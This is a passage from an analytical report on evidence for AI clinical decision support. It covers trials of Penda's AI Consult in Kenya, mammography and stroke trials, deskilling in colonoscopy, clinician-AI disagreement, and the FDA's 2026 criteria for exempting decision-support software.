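Penda also had to limit alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many unimportant ones. It set the thresholds by rewriting the prompt, which contains examples of red, yellow and green cases. Missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, continued to trigger red alerts because an officer can't safely choose tests without them. Incomplete patient histories had also triggered red alerts in early tests. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far more detailed notes than officers were used to writing, so Penda relaxed the rule. The team also fixed a fault in which acknowledging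 a red pop-up started a new check of a section the officer had not finished, which led to another red pop-up.

Officers needed coaching and encouragement as well as better software. In the first weeks, officers with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues for whom the AI ran in the background without showing its alerts. Penda then coached officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and told each officer how they ranked. The rate fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the other group. Some of this fall may reflect better notes rather than better care, since an officer can sometimes clear an alert by adding a sentence to the record. Without such a campaign, interest may fade. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that use declined steadily over four weeks in an emergency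 department pilot.

### Fewer errors, according to the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in their summary, but the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the researchers. Most of the others worked for Penda.

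A panel of 108 physicians selected by OpenAI rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The table covers the period after the first month. Its error rates were calculated from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
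|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

An error rate of 57% for treatment is very high. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* suggests that high starting rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement. Also, two raters reviewing the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

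Random disagreement among raters would not favor either group, but a preference for fuller notes would favor the AI Consult group. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. Some apparent errors in history-taking probably arose because clinicians asked questions but didn't write them down. Visits also took longer with AI Consult (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it), so the extra time may account for part of any real improvement.

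In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they had not improved, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the questions. Patients' behavior can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the drugs they wanted.

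Penda reviewed one death in each group. In the group without AI Consult, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The AI had raised several red alerts in that case, but they were hidden from the clinician. In the group with AI Consult, an infant with low blood oxygen died after the AI had recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not display reliably at that stage.

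### A trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the first large trial of AI Consult's effect on patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

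The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know the patient's group made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

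| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, plausible range 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. NPR reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures.

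The notes improved with AI Consult. When family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But officers who had it were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly or to start treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient, which exceeded the LLM's cost of 4 cents.

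### How adjustment can reverse a result

The raw odds ratio is 1.08, which slightly favors working without AI, but the adjusted ratio is 0.77, which favors working with it. Such a reversal can happen when the two groups' patients come from different clinics.

The trial randomized officers rather than patients, and each clinic had only a few officers, so the split was very uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the other. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The table shows how this can mislead, with two made-up clinics:

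| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) |

AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because half of the patients treated with AI attended Clinic B, where more patients do badly whoever treats them. Adjusting for clinic avoids this problem by comparing patients within each clinic before combining the results. Agweyu and colleagues' model also adjusted for individual officers, so one officer with many difficult patients could not distort the total.

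The adjusted figure is the better estimate here, and it was the trial's main analysis rather than an attempt to improve on a disappointing result. But it rests on only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer, which makes it hard to tell a weak officer from an unlucky one. The estimates favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence.

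The comparison may also understate what AI Consult can do. During Penda's earlier rollout, which ended four days before the trial began, officers with AI Consult learned to avoid some mistakes. The share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Any of them who then worked without AI in the trial probably kept some of what they had learned.

### Good advice that officers did not follow

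The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' decisions about the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

This looks like large-scale underreliance, but much of it was partial. Officers who rejected the advice outright made at most 232 of the 716 unjustified decisions, while officers who followed part of it made at least 289. For example, an officer might stop an unnecessary antibiotic but not order the test that the AI also recommended.

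Some of these officers may have had good reasons that weren't in the record, such as a patient who couldn't afford the test. The AI could also misjudge reasons that were in the record. In Korom and colleagues' survey, one clinician complained that the AI flagged injections as red even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down.

Reviewing red alerts also can't show how often the AI displayed a green check mark for a patient in danger, or how often the tool's advice is harmful in general. *IyàwóBench* (2026) cites an evaluation of an LLM-based tool in 16 Kenyan clinics in which 7.8% of management recommendations were actively harmful.

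The trial offered officers no extra incentives to use AI Consult. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell by 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and by 12.7% once Penda began coaching. A clinic that installs the software without the coaching may therefore benefit less.

### Why rare outcomes are hard to change

Four in 1,000 is a difference that matters to four families but is almost invisible in a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from a rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about this many patients in each group:

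*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic error, at the earlier study's rates | 34.5% | 29.0% | 1,100 |
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure, a quarter lower | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Treatment failure, a tenth lower | 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 |

These numbers are based on treating patients' results as independent. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by planning for 1.5 times as many patients. With the same allowance, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 110,000 patients in each group. At 90 patients per officer, that means about 1,200 officers in each group, compared with about 50 in the trial.

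The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Their adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, close to the third row of the table. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take more than 16,000 patients per group, with the allowance for shared officers. The trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one it estimated. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

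Effects on health are small in primary care partly because most patients get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If AI Consult prevented a treatment error in 7 of every 100 visits, and one error in 50 led to treatment failure, it would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%.

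The trial also left out some of the patients with the most to gain. It excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, which would probably have included the man with the torn aorta. And 14 days is too short to reveal some missed diagnoses. If Njeri had diagnosed the infant with a cold and sent him home, his heart defect might have caused no trouble for months, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

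### Breast screening, where there are cancers to count

Mammography screening finds cancer in a small but steady share of women, and a biopsy can confirm it, which makes it easier to measure whether AI helps. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI.

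Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The first row of the table comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one. Screening either missed them or took place before they were visible.

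| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI clearly found more cancers without recalling more healthy women. The evidence that AI reduces interval cancers is weaker. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that AI screening would be acceptable if it was unlikely to raise the rate by more than 20%, and it passed that test. But a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline. By the formula above, confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take almost 600,000 women in each group.

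Finding more cancers also does not necessarily save lives. AI screening found roughly 75 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could help settle this, since they should find fewer cancers if AI mainly finds them earlier.

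### Trials with sicker patients

Hospital patients have more serious outcomes to prevent, and some recent hospital trials have found a benefit. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a trial in 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 patients who had just had a stroke. At 38 of the hospitals, software analyzed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. Within three months, 2.9% of patients at these hospitals had another stroke, had a heart attack or died of a vascular cause, compared with 3.9% at the others. After a year, the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%.

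The size of this effect is hard to explain. New events dropped by about a quarter, but hospitals with the software delivered only slightly more of the recommended care than the others (91.4% versus 89.8%). The software may have improved care in ways this measure doesn't capture, or the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Neither disability nor deaths from all causes differed significantly between the two groups.

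*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which software read each patient's ECG and warned the physician if the patient was at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. Most of the benefit was among patients whose ECGs the AI had classified as high-risk.

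Faster care doesn't always improve results, even for serious illness. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* examined software that helps hospitals decide which stroke patients need a procedure to remove a clot. At smaller stroke centers, the time from brain scan to procedure fell from 120 minutes to 99, but patients did not recover significantly better. The study compared patients treated before and after the software was introduced, so other changes could have hidden a benefit or helped shorten the time to the procedure.

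A physician who is warned that a patient may die still has to decide what to do. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a planned trial to test whether AI warnings prevent cardiac arrests. The researchers also plan to record what clinicians do after a warning, such as moving the patient to intensive care early, to find out which actions account for any benefit.

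## What a clinician needs in order to oversee the AI

In most trials so far, clinicians could reject the software's advice, and many people regard this final say as the main protection for patients. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) lists official texts that require it, including the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization. In Bjelogrlic and colleagues' Geneva hospital panel, 84% of participants rated human review of automated decisions as critical, a higher share than for any other feature.

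Giving clinicians the final say protects patients only if they can recognize when the AI's advice is wrong and act on it. To do that, they need information to check the advice against, time to check it, the skill to judge the result, and the authority to reject the advice. If any one of these is missing, the other three may not help.

### How each condition can fail alone

Suppose a program flags the chest X-ray of the man with the torn aorta because of a pattern too faint for any human to see. The radiologist has experience, plenty of time and the authority to overrule the program, but she can't verify the flag by looking at the image. She can trust the flag, ignore it or order a CT scan. Zhu and colleagues cite the argument that clinicians who can't examine the basis of an AI's advice become "liability sinks", responsible for errors they could neither understand nor prevent.

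Clinicians may not have time to check an AI's output even when they have all the information they need. PULSE, the system for hormone disorders, could retrieve 200 abstracts for a physician to check, which would take more than three hours at a minute each. Checking for omissions can take as long as making the diagnosis. To be sure that a program has missed no cancer on a mammogram, a radiologist has to read the whole mammogram, which is the work the program was supposed to save. Experienced clinicians may not be any faster. When Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with 16 clinicians, the senior ones examined the data behind its predictions more actively than the junior ones and took slightly longer over their cases.

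A primary care physician may be unable to tell whether the AI's diagnosis of a rash is right, even with a clear photograph, plenty of time and complete freedom to disagree. In the skin experiment described earlier, primary care physicians working without AI ranked the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time.

A clinician may also lack the authority to overrule the AI. For example, a nurse may see a sepsis alert for a patient whose fast pulse has an obvious, harmless cause. She has the chart, the time and the experience to know that the alert is wrong, but hospital rules require her to start the sepsis protocol unless a physician cancels it, and the physician is in surgery. A hospital can also weaken clinicians' authority without such a rule, for example by requiring a written justification when they reject the AI's advice but not when they accept it.

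### Whether using AI erodes skill

Skill is harder for hospitals to secure than better scanners or longer appointments, because using the AI may weaken it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. The centers were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies without AI from the three months before it arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the AI arrived, while the physicians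 got used to it. Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the physicians seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths.

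A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. The most important change was probably in workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which allowed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that this increase may explain the result. Physicians in a hurry may inspect the bowel less carefully, but the researchers couldn't test this because they had no data on how long the inspections took.

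The patients in the later group were also slightly younger, and the researchers didn't know why more than a third of all patients had the procedure. Chance may have played a part too. The center with the highest detection rate before it began using the AI, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. If its first three months were unusually good, its rate would probably have fallen anyway.

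The table's last row has two possible explanations. Detection with the AI on was lower than detection without it had been a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Randomized trials have found that such software raises detection by about 8 points on average, so one might expect it to make up for a loss of skill. Since it didn't, hurry or a change in patients may have lowered both later figures. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because the physicians in them had also become worse at working without AI. If so, much of the apparent gain from 22.4% to 25.3% only restores detection that physicians had lost through using AI.

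The researchers later described the study as hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise grades the finding as a "signal", the label it uses for results from a single study or a weak design.

### A contrary result from Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian physicians performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

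| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced physicians while it was on. Their rate looked higher in the last phase than in the first, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which physician did each colonoscopy. The study therefore found no clear gain or loss of skill.

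This study is larger than the Polish one but doesn't refute it. When researchers measured the Polish physicians' unaided work, the physicians were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues point out that a loss of skill could be temporary and disappear once physicians stop using the AI. Their measure also ignores polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be where the Polish physicians' detection suffered most. The AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians even while it was on, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

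Time is also a problem in this study, because the inexperienced physicians had about a year and a half of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived, but extra practice could have hidden a loss there too.

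All these studies concern spotting growths on a screen, so they provide little evidence about whether a physician who asks an LLM for a differential diagnosis every day becomes worse at producing one.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

An experienced physician who has lost some skill can notice the decline and practice. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier performance to compare with, so a before-and-after study can't detect the missing skill. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raise this concern in a letter about the Polish study. They fear that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks rather than for polyps, and may never learn to search systematically as a good endoscopist does.

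The little evidence available is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six physicians, so differences in talent could explain the result. The inexperienced Norwegians had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so their results can't show what happens to someone who starts with AI.

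The effect on learning may depend on how much of the task the AI leaves to the trainee. A box around a polyp shows trainees where to look and can teach them as an instructor would by pointing to it. But an LLM that lists the likely diseases before trainees have thought about the patient deprives them of practice in making a diagnosis. Having them write down their own diagnosis first would preserve that practice, though experiments have not yet shown how much this protects skill.

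### Whether the loss matters if the AI is always there

Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to medicine and describe "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, physicians can give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills physicians need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre puts the case for accepting the loss of skill more bluntly, as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but adds that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

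Suppose, as a made-up example, that the AI finds 80 of every 100 growths, a physician alone finds 70, and their misses are independent. Together they would find 94. If the physician's skill declined, they would find fewer.

| Physician's own detection | Without AI | With AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 94 | 6 |
| 50% | 50 | 90 | 10 |

With the AI on, even the less skilled physician finds far more growths than the skilled one did alone. A hospital that cares only about total detection could reasonably accept the loss of skill, as long as the software works. But if the software fails for a day, the less skilled physician misses 50 growths instead of the 30 the skilled one would have missed.

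Even if the AI were always available, it would still make errors. Of the 20 growths that the AI misses, the skilled physician catches 14 and the less skilled one catches 10. If physicians stop searching and check only what the AI flags, they catch none. People can do without long division because calculators almost never make mistakes, but diagnostic AI makes many. A hospital therefore can't consistently argue both that its physicians no longer need the skill and that their review catches the AI's errors.

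van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular "AI-off" practice. The Polish centers already had a good deal of such practice, since 47% of the later colonoscopies took place without AI. If the fall in detection was a real loss of skill, simply alternating between the two was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback might work better, and simulators would avoid denying real patients any benefit of the AI.

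### When the clinician and the AI disagree

A clinician with all four conditions in place still has to decide what to do when the AI contradicts them. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a 75-year-old with sudden shortness of breath and a history of bleeding in the gut. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Medical guidelines don't settle which option is better.

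One option is to defer to the AI, and some philosophers argue that a physician who knows an AI is more accurate ought to do so, just as a generalist would normally follow a specialist. But the record this AI works from may not include everything the physician has learned, for example that the patient looks well and fears another bleed. The AI's average accuracy also doesn't show whether it is right about this patient.

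The official texts also allow the physician to overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that these texts don't explain when overruling is justified, and that overruling can do harm. For example, in 2015, staff at the British theme park Alton Towers overrode a computerized safety system on a roller coaster, and the resulting crash seriously injured five people.

The third option is to ask another physician. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue for it as follows:

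1. Two physicians with the same evidence are peers, so neither may dismiss the other's diagnosis without a justification.
2. They can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons.
3. An AI can't take part in such an exchange, because its output rests on correlations in data and it doesn't respond to reasons.
4. A physician who disagrees with an accurate AI therefore can't properly justify either following or rejecting it, yet remains responsible for the decision.

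One paper compares the AI to a trusted colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. Its "rule of disagreement" requires a second physician whenever the AI's diagnosis differs from the first physician's, but not when the two match.

The third premise needs updating, since an LLM does reply to arguments. But Lopez and colleagues found that arguing with one doesn't reliably settle who is right.

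The rule is appealing in practice because it saves work. In the 100-case example, the clinician and the AI give different answers in at least 28 cases, so a second physician would have to review those and could skip most of the other 72. But both are wrong in six cases, and if they make the same mistake, their shared answer would count as confirmed under the rule.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement between a physician and an AI needs justification too, because they can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence. They add that if every agreement also required a second physician, the AI would make diagnosis slower instead of faster. This objection to relying on agreement is weaker if the physician and the AI worked independently, because their agreement is then evidence for the answer.

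The rule also gives a busy physician a reason to agree with the AI, because disagreeing means finding a colleague. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that physicians might look at the AI's diagnosis first and fit their own to it. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues reject any single rule for handling disagreements, because the right response depends on what the disagreement is about. The table applies their distinctions to the examples used here.

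| Source of the disagreement | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Different information | The AI has only the X-ray, while the physician has measured unequal blood pressures | Check the missing fact and consider it together with the AI's answer |
| Different readings of the same information | The AI flags an X-ray that the physician considers normal | Order a better test or ask a second reader |
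| Different weighing of risks | Both accept that there is a clot, but one fears the clot more and the other a bleed | Discuss the risks with the patient |

A second physician helps most in the middle row. In the first row, a measurement may settle the question faster, and in the third, the colleague may only add another preference. A patient with a dangerous clot may not be able to wait for a second opinion. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the physician in their example could take the AI's advice into account by choosing a short course of blood thinners as a compromise. Such compromises suit decisions about how much to treat, but they are dangerous when one diagnosis rules out the treatment for the other, since even a reduced dose of blood thinner could kill the man with the torn aorta.

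The weakness of this approach is that a hurried clinician must first work out the type of disagreement. A hospital could make consulting a second physician the default and allow exceptions when a quick test would settle the question or the patient can't wait.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

How a hospital assigns responsibility for a decision may affect how carefully physicians handle disagreement with an AI. Liu and Wu tested this in a randomized trial, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in July 2026. They analyzed the results of 96 licensed physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, rated their confidence and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise theirs.

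A control group received no special instructions. The other three groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers, and saw reminders of it during the cases. One statement gave the physician full responsibility and another split it equally. In the third, "dynamic" version, the reminder appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
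|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4 points |

Making physicians fully responsible did not noticeably improve their diagnoses, although the data are compatible with a change of about 9 points in either direction. This is some evidence against the idea that accountability alone makes people check an AI more carefully. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but this could be due to chance. Equal responsibility had a much clearer effect on the gap between confidence and accuracy. The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (plausible range 4.3 to 20.7).

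The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the differences arose when physicians responded to the AI. The equal and dynamic groups both revised their answers more often than the other two, but with opposite results. The dynamic group must have been better at choosing which answers to change. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The trial also can't separate the effect of the message about responsibility from the effect of its timing. A neutral prompt to look again, shown at the moment of disagreement, might have worked just as well.

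Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The paper describes simple randomization, followed by the exclusion of nine physicians who failed attention checks. That procedure would leave exactly 24 physicians in each of the four groups only about once in a thousand trials, so the description is probably incomplete. The researchers had recorded their plan in advance but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The journal's editor advises readers to assess the paper's claims carefully.

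The statements had no legal force, and no patient could be harmed. In a clinic, physicians might respond more strongly to a reminder that they could be blamed for a real injury. They might also learn to click past it, and ten cases are too few to show how soon that would happen.

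## What the law requires and who is liable

The law divides responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and the makers of AI tools. Device law determines what makers must show before they can sell a tool, and liability law determines who pays if a patient is harmed. Both rely heavily on the clinician. In the United States, for example, a tool can be exempt from device regulation if the clinician can check its advice.

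### The four US criteria

US law generally treats software for diagnosing disease as a medical device, which often means that the maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. To qualify, the software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as an ECG machine.
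2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

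Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device.

Independent review is the hardest criterion to apply. The FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they developed it, how well it performed in tests and which patients those tests included. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient.

Two of the FDA's examples show that citing sources is not enough by itself to make a program exempt. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can be exempt if it identifies the guidelines it uses and shows how the patient's data match them. A program that ranks depression treatments using published studies is a device if it doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient.

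In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also can't be exempt. The agency reasons that clinicians making such decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

None of the four criteria mentions urgency, and the FDA's guidance is not legally binding. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

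### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and published a slightly corrected version on January 29, which is still current. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the January 6 version with the 2022 guidance. Three of the changes matter most for diagnostic tools.

Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion, so the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a change in the law.

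The FDA also used to treat any risk score for a specific disease as a device. It no longer oversees some scores, such as the one for future heart disease described earlier. The same score remains under oversight if it predicts events in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA doesn't specify how far ahead a score must predict to avoid oversight.

The third change lets makers describe their methods in less detail. This protects trade secrets and may make clinicians more likely to read the description, but it also gives them less information to check.

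### An image reader, a sepsis alert and an LLM

The table applies the criteria to three kinds of tool, based mainly on the FDA's own examples.

| Criterion | Chest X-ray reader | Sepsis alert | LLM that lists diagnoses from typed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Fails | Depends on the data; fails if it analyzes hourly pulse readings | Meets it, unless the clinician uploads a scan or ECG trace |
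| Uses medical information | Fails | Can meet it | Can meet it, if the information comes from accepted sources |
| Gives recommendations, not directives | Fails if it flags a specific disease | Fails | A list can meet it; a single diagnosis fails, but the FDA may not enforce the rules |
| Independent review | Makes no difference | Fails because the decision is urgent | Disputed |
| Result | Device | Device | Depends on its purpose and design |

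The program that reads the chest X-ray of the man with the torn aorta is a device, and would still be one if it only listed possible diagnoses. A program that works from the radiologist's written report can be exempt, because the FDA treats the report as medical information.

The FDA explicitly classifies software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device. Part of its reasoning relies on urgency, which a critic could argue the statute doesn't allow it to consider. Even without that reasoning, the alert would fail the third criterion as the FDA interprets it, because it gives a specific diagnostic output.

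LLMs are the hardest case. The FDA's examples of software it doesn't intend to regulate include a program that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. That sounds much like an LLM, but the FDA doesn't mention LLMs in any of its examples.

One problem is that the same LLM can be used for both urgent and non-urgent questions. A physician may have time to review its answer about a patient's long-standing fatigue, but has no time when deciding whether to give a blood thinner for sudden chest pain. The criteria depend on the maker's intended use, so a maker could describe its LLM as a tool for non-urgent questions even though emergency physicians use it for urgent ones.

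It is also unclear what counts as the basis for an LLM's recommendation. A maker can argue that a physician who sees the relevant findings and guidelines can check each diagnosis against the patient. A critic can reply that the FDA also expects information about the data and tests behind the software, and that the reasons an LLM gives may not be what produced its answer.

The FDA began a public discussion of these tools in August 2026. The agency's discussion paper proposes judging risk by how much the software does independently and how serious an error would be, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). Testing would partly resemble a physician's training and licensing. The software would first take standardized tests of knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm its performance in more realistic conditions, for example by running it on real patients without letting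 it affect their care.

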